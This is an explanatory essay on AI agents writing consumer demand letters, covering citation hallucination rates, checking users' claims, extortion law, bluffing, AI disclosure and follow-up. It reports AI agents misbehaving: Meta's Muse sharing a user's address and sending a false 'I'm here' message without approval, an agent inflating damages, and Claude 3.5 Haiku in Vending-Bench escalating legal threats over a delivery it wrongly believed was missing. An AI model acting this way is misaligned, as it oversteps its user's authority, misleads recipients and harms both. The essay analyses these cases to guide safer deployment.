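Errors in statements of law are unusually well documented because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

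New cases are becoming rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By November 23 he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although late additions could raise that. Charlotin mainly attributes the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

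The total is a less reliable guide for letters. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An invented case in a letter to a plumber would enter the database only if the dispute reached court, and the plumber is much less likely than a judge to look it up. Legal training doesn't always prevent these errors either. Licensed lawyers account for more than 800 of the cases, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

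Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often models invent citations. They gave eight successive default models of free ChatGPT the same 92 drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.57%. At that rate, a letter with five citations would have about a 29% chance of containing at least one invented citation. Newer models have since replaced these, but the increase shows that a deployer cannot assume every update will improve accuracy.

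Relying on a model's memory is particularly risky. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models without search tools could name the cases that courts had cited in real opinions. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100, though the test was harsh because a different but valid case earned no credit. More worryingly, for 20 of the models, over 94% of the poor answers named a specific case instead of expressing uncertainty. Instructing the models to abstain when unsure reduced confident inventions but did not make the citations more accurate. The agent therefore needs to look cases up, even if its instructions warn it against guessing.

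A lookup shows that a case exists. As Hicks stresses, it does not show that the case supports the point, or that no later court has overturned it. Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 could find errors of different kinds when it had access to search tools and legal databases. They inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and added some false case summaries that models had written. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give the share of each kind that GPT-5 caught:

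| Error | Share caught | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | A database lookup |
| The citation belongs to a different case | 97.1% | A database lookup |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% | The full opinion, read carefully |
| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% | The full opinion |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | A copy with the official page numbers |

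The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often lack the official ones. Overall, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors, but its combined score for accuracy and completeness implies that about half of its warnings were false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent has to look at the source again, which is a much smaller problem than a false statement of law in a letter.

*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also hallucinated, between 17% and 33% of the time. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, October 2025) reported that four AI tools outperformed practising lawyers on 200 research questions, though the lawyers did better on issues that needed more nuance. In the August 2026 research test, Vals AI found that every model scored 6 to 17 points lower when it had to reconcile conflicting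 authorities. A dispute that crosses state lines or depends on a recent change in the law therefore needs particular care.

Most consumer complaints need no case law. The agent can open the current text of the statute or the regulator's guidance and cite that, leaving out any case it has not read. A bad citation can also hurt a user with a good claim. Mohamed and Curran advise businesses to treat nonexistent cases as a sign of unverified AI drafting, which calls for closer review but not automatic dismissal.

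### How far to doubt the user

Checking the user's own account is more delicate than checking a citation, because the agent works for her. Lawyers face the same problem. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, they should resolve doubts about evidence in the client's favour but must not ignore an obvious falsehood. They generally have no duty to volunteer unhelpful facts to the other side, but they may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third party, which includes endorsing a client's statement that they know is false.

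An agent has good reasons to put the user's account forward even when a record conflicts with it. Unlike the agent, she was there. The record often belongs to the firm she is complaining about, and complaints are one of the main ways firms discover that their records are wrong. If the agent always believed the record, it would turn away the people who most need help. The firm can investigate and reply, but the user may have nobody else to argue for her.

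An agent with access to a user's mailbox may know more than a lawyer who has heard only the client's story. Suppose it finds an email in which the user thanks the courier for a parcel she now says never arrived. Sending her claim anyway would be deceptive and would conflict with the rule in Anthropic's constitution that Claude should not deceive the people it deals with. Adding "she reports that" would make the sentence literally true, but the recipient would still assume that the sender knew of nothing so damaging to the claim.

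Much of this disagreement is about what it means for a record to contradict the user. A courier's entry is evidence against her, but the courier could have made a mistake. Her own email is much harder to explain. In both cases, the agent should tell her what it found and why it wants to change the letter before changing it. If the evidence is the courier's entry, the agent should ask for her explanation and then attribute the account to her in the letter. If it is her own email, the agent should refuse to make the claim unless she can explain the email, for example if it was about another parcel.

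More serious accusations also need stronger evidence. If all a user knows is that her parcel is missing, an agent can rely on her word to ask the firm where it went, but not to assert that a named driver stole it.

### The delivery record in the dishwasher case

A first draft might read, "You failed to deliver my dishwasher and owe me $640." The receipt can establish that the user ordered and paid for the dishwasher. The user says it never arrived, but the delivery record conflicts with that. Whether the seller failed to deliver it, and therefore owes a refund, depends on both the facts and the law.

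The record is consistent with the narrower claim that she does not have the dishwasher, since a driver could have left it next door without anyone telling her. The agent should ask her whether she has spoken to the neighbour and whether she ever agreed to a delivery there. It should also search her mailbox for a delivery notice or a message from the neighbour.

Even an accurate record might not defeat her claim. In the UK, for example, a shop is generally responsible for loss of or damage to goods it sends to a consumer until she, or someone she has chosen to receive them, has them. A neighbour she didn't choose would not count. The rules differ elsewhere, so the agent must check the law where she lives and the terms of the sale.

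If she says that she has not received the dishwasher and never agreed to the neighbour, the letter could read:

> She paid $640 for a dishwasher and says she has not received it. According to your delivery record, it went to a neighbour, which she says she did not agree to. Please tell us the address where it was accepted, and send any signature or photograph. If you cannot show that she received it, she asks for a refund.

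If the user's claim is good, this letter gives her a way to get her money back. If she is mistaken, it may help her find out where the dishwasher went without accusing the seller of anything. If she knocks next door and finds it in the hallway, the agent should not send the letter.

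## What the agent may ask for and what it may threaten

The agent has to be able to defend what it demands and threatens in a letter, as well as the facts it states. Even with every fact right, it can demand too much money, set an impossible deadline or threaten something the user would never do.

### The sum, the legal basis and the deadline

Suppose a removal firm breaks a television the user bought for $900 three years ago, and she wants $900 plus $500 for a ruined weekend. Courts often award only what an item was worth just before it was damaged. If similar used televisions sell for $350, and she paid a repair shop $40 to confirm that hers was beyond repair, the agent can support a claim for $390. It should explain why this is less than she hoped for, and look up whether the law where she lives allows compensation for the weekend. It should not inflate the damages, as an agent running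 a vending-machine business did.

The Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction on Pre-Action Conduct, which applies in England, is a good template. The claimant's letter should normally give the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts, what the claimant wants and, if that is money, how the amount was calculated. A removal firm that can see the calculation can accept a $350 item and dispute a $40 one. Under the Practice Direction, a firm that rejects the claim should give its reasons and identify the facts it disputes. The legal basis can be one sentence, such as "your terms make you liable for breakages", provided the agent has read the terms.

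The Practice Direction's usual 14 days for a reply do not apply when a business claims a debt from an individual, because a separate protocol covers those claims. According to National Debtline, a debt advice service, the individual has 30 days from the date on the letter to reply. The business should state the debt, any interest, the details of the agreement and what the person is currently paying, and enclose a reply form. A deployer therefore needs separate templates if it serves both shoppers, who can give a shop 14 days to reply, and shops chasing customers over unpaid bills, which should allow 30.

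A shorter deadline can be fair if the agent explains the reason in the letter, for example that the user needs a hotel room tomorrow. Sending a letter does not pause the time limit for going to court, so the agent should look up that limit before offering the recipient more time.

English judges overlook minor slips, but a claimant who breaks the rules can be denied interest on the award even after winning. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a letter written in anticipation of a court case risks proceedings for contempt. The Civil Justice Council's *Review of Pre-Action Protocols* (2025) proposes a new general protocol, so the rules may change.

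### A four-part test for threats

Before a letter threatens any step, the agent should check four things:

1. **The step is lawful**, and so is threatening it to get what the user wants.
2. **It is open to this user.** An ombudsman may not cover the firm, or the time limit for a lawsuit may have passed.
3. **The user intends to take it** if the recipient refuses. Few people would really sue over $30.
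4. **The user has approved it.** She may intend to sue but not want to say so yet.

The test adapts a rule from the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977. Under the U.S. Code's *False or misleading representations* section, a debt collector may not threaten a step that it cannot legally take or does not intend to take. The test also requires the user's approval, because a collector knows its own plans, whereas an agent knows only what the user has told it. The same section bars collectors from misstating the amount of a debt, falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer, and sending papers that look like court documents. An agent should avoid all of these too.

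Like the *Clomon* rule, this law does not bind a consumer's own agent, so a shopper's agent that bluffs about suing a shop does not violate it. Its ban on empty threats is still worth following, because a self-employed plumber who receives a legal threat may be no better than a debtor at telling whether it is real.

Users are often undecided about legal action, and an agent can say so. A federal court in New York held that a debt collector's letter warning of a referral to a lawyer for "possible legal options" was not an empty threat (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). An agent could write that the user is considering a small claims case, if she is. It should not copy the letter's heading, "Pre-Legal Notice", which could alarm the recipient without giving them any information.

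### When a demand becomes extortion

A threat can be a crime even when the threatened step is legal. The California Supreme Court's *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006) concerned a letter to the dancer Michael Flatley from D. Dean Mauro, a lawyer whose client accused Flatley of rape. Flatley said the encounter was consensual. Mauro threatened to sue, to send press releases to a long list of news organisations, and to expose any immigration, tax or social security violations that came to light. By phone, he demanded seven figures and threatened to "ruin" Flatley.

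The court held that this was criminal extortion, not an ordinary settlement negotiation as Mauro argued. In California, extortion includes threatening to accuse someone of a crime, or to reveal something disgraceful about them, in order to get money. This applies even if the accusation is true, the recipient owes the money and the sender could lawfully have gone to the police. A vague accusation can also be extortion, since vagueness can make it more frightening.

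The court stressed that the facts were extreme and that even belligerent letters threatening a lawsuit, a report or publicity are not necessarily extortion. Later decisions differ on which threats this permits. In the California Court of Appeal's *Mendoza v. Hamzeh* (2013), a lawyer wrote to the manager of a print shop demanding more than $75,000. If the manager did not pay, the lawyer would sue and report the alleged fraud to prosecutors, the tax authorities, the Better Business Bureau and customers. The letter was much milder than Mauro's, and an agent might easily write something like it. The court still found extortion, because the lawyer had tied the reports to a demand for money.

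In *Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that a lawyer's letter was not extortion. A homeowner wanted $125,000 from a contractor, whose lawyer replied that a lawsuit might lead Apple, the homeowner's employer, to investigate the homeowner's dealings with its vendors. The contractor claimed that the homeowner had not wanted building permits because the money for the work came from kickbacks. The allegation was therefore reasonably connected to the dispute about missing permits, and the lawyer had not threatened to report anyone to the authorities. The court read *Flatley* narrowly, holding that it applies only when a lawyer acts entirely outside ordinary professional conduct.

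A threat can amount to extortion even when it is sent separately from the demand for money. Littler's *Pay Me or Else* describes a dismissed employee whose lawyer first demanded $675,000 for defamation and other claims. A later message threatened to report the company's chief executive to federal authorities over an unrelated matter. According to California Wage and Hour Law's *Stenehjem v. Sareen* (2014), the court found extortion even though the threatening message named no sum, because earlier messages had. An agent could create the same problem by asking for money in one message and mentioning the tax office in a later one, so it should check each draft against the whole correspondence.

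### Reports to the authorities

Some lawyers face a stricter rule than the criminal law. Under Rule 3.10 in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 3. Advocate*, a lawyer may not threaten criminal, administrative or disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. The lawyer may still threaten a lawsuit, mention "all available legal remedies", or actually report the other side. When California was revising this rule, Hendlin reported that eleven other jurisdictions banned only threats of criminal charges and another eleven had a broader ban like California's.

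The North Carolina State Bar's *When May a Lawyer Threaten the Other Party with Criminal Prosecution* gives the traditional reasons for bans on such threats. Criminal law exists to protect society, and using it to collect money subverts that purpose. Such threats may also frighten people out of defending themselves. The American Bar Association (ABA) left the ban out of its Model Rules, which most states follow, because it considered the ban too broad, and unnecessary since other rules already covered extortion. In a 1992 opinion, the ABA said that lawyers may raise possible criminal charges if the charges are well founded and related to the civil claim.

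The North Carolina State Bar gives three examples. A shopkeeper's lawyer may mention prosecution when asking a customer to make good a bad cheque. An investor who lost $50,000 to fraud may not demand $75,000 for staying silent, and a wife may not use her husband's tax fraud to get a better divorce settlement.

An agent should follow California's rule everywhere, because the agent may misjudge which law applies and because agreeing to hide a serious crime in return for money can itself be a crime. Users like the shopkeeper lose some legitimate leverage this way, but they can still claim the money and decide separately whether to call the police.

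Suppose a user gets food poisoning and saw rats in the restaurant's kitchen. If she reports the rats to the health inspector and separately asks the restaurant to refund her $60 meal, the inspector can protect other diners whether or not she gets the money. If she writes "pay me $300 or I call the inspector" and the restaurant pays, the rats stay, and she has been paid to withhold a report that mattered mostly to other people. The agent can ask the user whether she would still make the report if the recipient paid in full. If she would, the agent should not offer to withhold it.

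Unlike a health inspector, an ombudsman has the job of settling individual disputes, so the agent can warn that the user will take her case to one if the two sides cannot agree, just as it can warn of a lawsuit. Posting a review is more like reporting to a health inspector. The user may post an honest review, but the agent should not offer to withhold it in exchange for money, even if she approves.

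### Bluffing

Human negotiators often exaggerate, and their opponents allow for it. An experienced buyer knows that a seller who calls a price final may still lower it. ABA Model Rule 4.1 bans knowingly false statements to third parties but can permit such exaggeration. Under a comment in the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, which follows the ABA text, estimates of value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily statements of material fact.

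Specific claims that the other side could rely on do count as statements of fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives as examples a false cost figure and evidence that does not exist, and adds that a client cannot require a lawyer to lie. Lawyers disagree about whether it is harmless to lie about a client's "bottom line", the least the client would accept. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* argues that it is not, citing the word "ordinarily" in the rule's comment and two ABA opinions.

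These rules bind lawyers, not AI agents, although an agent's drafting may raise the separate issue of practising law without a licence. Anthropic's constitution is stricter than Rule 4.1 because it bans almost all lying. If the user would settle for $400, the agent can still ask for $640 and decline to reveal her minimum, but it may not write that she will refuse anything below $640. This puts her at a small disadvantage, because a false "final offer" sometimes works and the firm on the other side may be bluffing too.

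A false threat to sue is worse than an exaggerated price. A claims handler at a large insurer reads many such threats and learns how few lead to a lawsuit, but a tenant who gets one letter a year lacks the experience to discount it. If agents bluff routinely, experienced recipients will also stop believing their threats, and users who would go to court will find it harder to settle.

Rule 4.1 covers only what a lawyer knows to be false, so it does little to prevent an AI system's honest mistakes. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) include a comment that lawyers must verify the existence and accuracy of legal authorities they cite to clients or other parties. That duty would cover demand letters as well as court filings, and it suits agents better than a ban on deliberate lies alone.

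### Weak claims that recipients pay anyway

A claimant can use a truthful letter to get money from a recipient who probably owes nothing. Suppose the claimant demands $2,000 from a firm and has a 5% chance of winning in court, where the firm would spend $5,000 on its defense. On its merits, the claim is worth $100 (5% of $2,000). Fighting it would cost the firm $5,100 on average, so it would save money by paying $1,000 to settle.

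US law firms reported this kind of pressure in 2026. Mohamed and Curran warn that AI helps claimants start more disputes and produce more letters and motions in each one, which raises defence costs even when a claim is weak. ZwillGen's *Privacy Lawsuits and Demands* (2026) describes a Californian without a lawyer who sent many companies near-identical demands about tracking on their websites. ZwillGen infers from the similarity and volume that AI wrote them. One company won in arbitration, but only after substantial legal work. In another dispute, the claimant answered a motion with a 12-page brief in less than 24 hours. Businesses also pay most arbitration fees, which may push them further toward settling.

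Both law firms represent businesses, and neither gives figures on how often its clients pay weak claims. Mohamed and Curran advise against paying such claims just to avoid the cost of responding, because this encourages repeat and copycat claims. They also tell businesses not to treat the use of AI, or the lack of a lawyer, as evidence that a claim is weak.

A lawyer might have refused to bring some of these cases. ABA Model Rule 3.1 requires a claim to have a non-frivolous basis in law and fact, and the ABA's *The Ethical Prohibition Against Pursuing Frivolous Claims and Lawyers' Duty to Investigate* (2016) finds similar rules in almost every US jurisdiction. A weak claim can meet this standard, because a good-faith argument for changing the law is enough. The rule covers legal proceedings, not every letter, but an agent that takes over a lawyer's work should apply it to letters too.

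Before demanding money, the agent should be able to explain why the recipient owes it without mentioning the cost of fighting the claim. A claim with a 30% chance of winning on an unsettled point of law may well meet this test, as long as the letter does not present the law as settled. The agent should never set the sum just below the recipient's likely legal bill, because that bill has nothing to do with what the user lost.

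### Two versions of the dishwasher demand

Suppose the user confirms that she does not have the dishwasher and never agreed to a delivery next door. The terms of sale promise delivery to her home. She has decided to go to small claims court if the seller refuses to refund her, and she has approved a letter that says so. An acceptable version could read:

> She paid $640 for a dishwasher (receipt attached) and says she has not received it. According to your record, it went to a neighbour, which she says she did not agree to. Your terms promise delivery to her home. Within 14 days, please refund the $640 or send proof that she received the dishwasher. If you do neither, she intends to file in small claims court.

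An unacceptable version could read:

> Your driver stole a dishwasher. By law, you owe triple damages of $1,920. Pay within 24 hours or our lawyers will file the lawsuit they have prepared. We will also report the driver to the police, tell the tax office about your cash sales and post the story on every review site.

| Acceptable version | Unacceptable version | Problem with the unacceptable version |
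|---|---|---|
| She says she has not received it | The driver stole it | Nobody has evidence of a theft |
| Mentions the delivery record | Leaves it out | It avoids the main point in dispute |
| $640, with a receipt | $1,920 | The agent has found no law that triples her loss |
| Relies on the terms of sale | "By law" | The seller cannot check an unnamed law |
| Refund or proof | Payment only | A seller who is in the right has no way to answer |
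| 14 days | 24 hours | The seller may need longer to question the driver |
| A small claims case that she intends to file | A lawsuit that lawyers have prepared | There are no lawyers and no prepared lawsuit |
| No mention of the police | A police report unless the seller pays | It offers silence about an alleged crime for money |
| No mention of tax | A tax report unless the seller pays | It has nothing to do with the dishwasher |
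| No mention of reviews | Bad publicity unless the seller pays | It offers her silence for money |

If she later finds evidence that the driver took the dishwasher, she can report it to the police even if the seller has already refunded her.

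## Telling the recipient that an AI agent is writing

The acceptable dishwasher letter refers to the user as "she", so the seller can tell that somebody else wrote it. The seller can't tell that the writer is software, or whether the user has read the letter. Adding the words "AI-generated" would tell the seller that software wrote it, but not whether the user has read it.

### Four things a recipient may want to know

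A recipient may have four questions, each needing its own answer: whether an AI wrote the message, whether an AI decided to send it, whom the agent acts for, and whether a person has read it.

| How the letter came about | Who wrote it | Who decided to send it | Has the user read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She edits a chatbot's draft and emails it herself | The AI and the user | The user | Yes |
| She approves the agent's letter in an app | The AI | The user | Yes |
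| The agent sends a reminder under a plan she approved | The AI | The agent, within her plan | No |
| The agent answers the seller overnight on the instruction "get my money back" | The AI | The agent | No |

A user who signs a chatbot's draft adopts it as her own. She can explain each sentence if the seller rings her, and she is responsible for any that are false. People have long signed letters that a friend or an advice charity wrote for them, and few recipients expect them to mention the help. But if an AI agent sends a letter that no person has read, the user may not learn what it claims until the seller phones her.

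A label that shows only that an AI wrote a complaint hides whether the user read it first. Suppose users read half of all AI-written complaints before they go out, and 90% of those are accurate, compared with 60% of the rest. A seller who knows only that an AI wrote the complaint should put its chance of being accurate at 75%, which is unfair to careful users and benefits careless ones. A line stating whether the user read the complaint would let the seller distinguish between the two groups.

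The seller also needs to know whose complaint it is, at least to find the order. Riedl and Desai call the lack of this information the "disclosure problem". Although agency law has rules for principals who stay hidden, it encourages agents to name them, so that liability falls on the right party if a dispute arises.

### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that acts across a user's apps, in September 2026. Later that month Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Chatbots Behaving Badly, a blog by Markus Brinsa, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Muse accepted an offer of $10 for a used keyboard listed at CA$15 and sent the buyer, Usman, the address of Robb's building. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter. At 9:27 he received the message "Yep, I'm here!" from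 Robb's account. Robb was not at home and did not know he had a buyer. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb described the incident on Threads and posted a screenshot of Muse's explanation. In it, Muse called the 9:27 message an auto-reply and accepted the blame, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. David Singleton of the Muse team responded that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission. Robb disputes this and says Muse did not ask about the sale until the buyer was already outside. This incident is better documented than the FBI story. Robb also gave an interview to Sataua (2026), whose *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* reports that he and the buyer eventually made amends.

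Robb had contributed to the problem. He gave Muse his address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" when it asked for permission to run the listing. He also told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human". Many users would ask for that tone, and it led to first-person messages that looked exactly like Robb's own.

Usman knew whose keyboard he was buying but had no reason to suspect that software was answering. If he had known, he might have asked to hear from Robb before bringing his family. Labelling the messages as AI-written would not have made "I'm here" true, though. That statement implies that the speaker has looked around the room, which Muse could not do. An agent should therefore write about the user in the third person and say where she is only if she has told it. This matters just as much in a complaint, where an agent that writes "I am at home without heating"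 may bring an engineer to an empty house.

The agent that reportedly emailed an embassy in June 2026 signed the message as an AI agent. The signature gave embassy staff a reason to ask whether a person had approved the email. Usman had not approved it, and the signature could not make up for that. Even if an agent discloses that it is an AI, the recipient is still left to answer a message that nobody wanted to send.

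### Agents on the phone

On the phone, most listeners assume a natural-sounding voice belongs to a person, so the agent should identify itself as an AI in its first sentence. The recipient may then hang up. A Meta employee who had Muse, the company's AI agent, call an insurance company complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI", according to *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

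Meta responded by letting human contractors make some of the calls. It turned this on for half of its employees, and an executive wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. But Meta had not properly told users that a person might make their calls. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an internal post about a tester who shared information on the assumption that only software would handle it, and learned only after the call that a person had made it. The executive called the lack of disclosure "a miss" and said that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now.

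The user also needs to know who is speaking for her. If she asks Muse to dispute a hospital bill, she may not want a stranger in a call centre to read about her illness. Keverenge reports in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (2026) that these calls are no longer limited to a test, and that Muse has phoned US businesses since November 2026 for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month.

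### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws protect consumers from companies that use bots. Few cover a consumer's agent that writes to a company.

| Rule | Who must disclose what | Does it cover a consumer's agent that contacts a company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The company that markets an AI system must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | Probably, if an employee deals with the agent |
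| California's bot law (2018) | Anyone who would otherwise use a bot online to deceive people into a sale or a vote must disclose the bot | Rarely, because a complaint is not a sale |
| Utah's AI law (2024, amended in 2025) | A business must disclose generative AI when a consumer clearly asks | No |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | A business must tell consumers about a chatbot that they could take for a person | No |
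| US federal rules on artificial voices | The caller must say who is responsible for the call | Yes, but the caller need not mention AI |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus but did not change the substance of Article 50's transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that the Act requires "providers" to inform people that they are interacting with AI, and "deployers" to label deepfakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. A company is a provider if it puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the firm behind a travel app can be one even if it did not train the model.

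The duty to inform extends to the "natural persons concerned", not only to the provider's own customers. An airline employee who exchanges emails with a passenger's agent therefore seems to be covered, unless it is already obvious that the writer is an AI. A single letter is a harder case, because an employee who only reads it may not be interacting with the agent. When the European Commission (2026) announced its guidelines on Article 50, it named "chatbots and AI agents" as examples of systems that interact with people. The guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

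The passenger has no duty of her own under Article 50, because the Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and since December 2, 2026 this has applied to systems already on the market before August. A claims handler needs software to detect these marks.

California's law is narrower than its title suggests. It bans using a bot to mislead a person online about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Muse's messages to Usman were about a sale, though in Toronto, but a request for a refund would rarely be covered. The laws in Utah and Maine do matter when a business makes the demand. If a shop's agent chases a customer in Maine over an unpaid bill, the customer may have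 a right to know that the sender is a chatbot.

The federal rules on calls apply to consumers as well as businesses. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller generally needs consent to use an artificial voice in a call to a mobile phone, but usually not in a call to a company's landline. A self-employed plumber who uses a mobile for work may therefore have more protection than an insurer, although a plumber who gives customers the number has arguably agreed to calls about the job. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers should also have to disclose that they are using AI. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a court could still decide that the Act does not cover a live conversation with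 an AI.

Developers' rules partly fill the gap. Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. That would help a claims handler who suspects an AI is writing and asks, but not someone like Usman, who never thought to ask.

### How people treat messages with an AI label

The hang-ups on Muse fit the results of an older experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to a skilled salesperson. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Told this, customers cut the conversation short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

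Disclosure also affects trust in the person who uses the AI. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with people in roles such as professor, analyst and manager. Those who disclosed that they had used AI for a task consistently earned less trust than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. A user who hides her agent therefore avoids the loss of trust that comes with disclosure, but risks a larger one if someone exposes her.

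Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found no such penalty in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly affect how persuasive the message was or how accurate people thought it was.

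None of these experiments involved a complaint, but the contrast between them suggests how disclosure might affect one. A reader can judge a policy argument by its content, whereas a customer on a sales call has to rely on the caller. A complaint with a receipt and a delivery record is more like the policy argument. A complaint that rests on the user's word ("the engineer was rude to me") depends on trust, so an AI label would probably hurt it more, and users with the least paperwork might lose the most from disclosure.

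### Should every AI-written letter carry a label?

A rule that every AI-written letter must carry a label would be simple, but it would have drawbacks. A firm could use the label as an excuse not to pay, and the insurer's staff hung up without finding out whether the claim was valid. The label also reveals something about the user. Some people use an agent because they have a disability or find phone calls distressing, and they may not want a shop to know that.

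These users may even have a right to the help. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled people, and Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether having Muse ring a service on somebody's behalf could be one. Loosemore also worries that people will misuse the Act to force their agents on services. A firm that refuses every AI caller may shut out customers who cannot manage the call themselves, but it may have no way to deal with abusive callers if it must accept them all.

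Limiting the duty to disclose to messages that an agent sends itself would avoid many of its drawbacks. A user who reads a draft, signs it and sends it herself would not have to mention the AI, just as she would not mention a friend's help. If the agent sends the message or makes the call, it would tell the recipient that it is an AI and whether the user has approved what it says. The user would not have to explain why she uses an agent. The agent could still send a tip to an inspector who accepts anonymous ones, saying that it acts for a customer who does not want to be named.

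Recipients may still ignore valid claims, so a disclosure rule would be fairer if it also barred firms from rejecting a claim solely because an agent sent it. A firm could still ask for proof that the agent may act for the customer. Without that protection, agents that disclose will lose some good claims. They should disclose anyway, because the recipient may otherwise rely on first-hand testimony that nobody gave. Where a claim depends on the user's word, the agent can offer a draft for her to send.

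### Proving that the agent may act

Anyone can type "I act for your customer" in an email. A fraudster could use that claim to learn where a customer lives or to redirect a refund, so the recipient has good reason to check it.

An email from the address on the order is some evidence, but it shows only that the sender has access to the mailbox. Every message to Usman came from Robb's real account. It is safer for the seller to call the customer on the number it already has, because a fraudster who invents a letter cannot change that number. This works well for a $640 dishwasher, but poorly for a firm with thousands of $10 claims.

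An agent identifier is a code that the recipient can look up with the company that runs the agent. The entry could show whether the agent is still active, which order it may discuss and whom to contact if it misbehaves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that computers can check automatically. It builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation credential links the two and sets out what the agent may do. The recipient must trust whoever issues the credentials. A small shop may also have no software to read them, so a web page with the same information would still be useful.

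A person should also be available to answer questions. For a consumer's letter, this can be the user herself if she is willing to take calls. Otherwise, the deployer should name an employee who can stop the agent and pass a message to her. A shared inbox that the same agent answers would not count. The recipient should not ask for more proof than it needs. A shop that answers any customer who quotes an order number has no reason to demand a passport scan just because the customer uses an agent.

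Proof of authority can limit what the agent can concede. If the letter clearly states that only the user can accept an offer, the seller will find it much harder to hold her to a settlement she never approved.

### A signature for the dishwasher letter

The user has read and approved the first letter, so the agent can state this in the signature. For the two reminders under her plan, the second line should read, "The buyer approved a plan for reminders but has not read this one." The signature identifies her by order number because the seller already has her name and address.

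> An AI agent wrote and sent this letter for the buyer on order 48213, who read and approved it on March 3. You can speak to her by calling the number on the order. The agent reads replies to this email first. You can check that the agent may act for her by entering code DW-7731 on the website of the company that runs the agent. The page also names an employee who can stop the agent. The agent may discuss this order, but only the buyer can accept a settlement.

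## Following up, escalating and stopping

If the seller doesn't answer the dishwasher letter, the agent must decide whether to wait, write again or take a harsher step. Sending another message takes the agent almost no effort, so a complaint based on a mistake can escalate quickly.

### A missing delivery in Vending-Bench

The best-documented example comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The model ordered stock by email, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run.

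In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, paid a supplier for goods and checked its own stock once, before they arrived. It concluded that the supplier had charged it and sent nothing. The supplier had sent the goods, but Haiku never checked again and wrote to the supplier every day instead. Its first letters gave 30 days' notice of legal action, and later letters shortened the deadline, eventually to one second.

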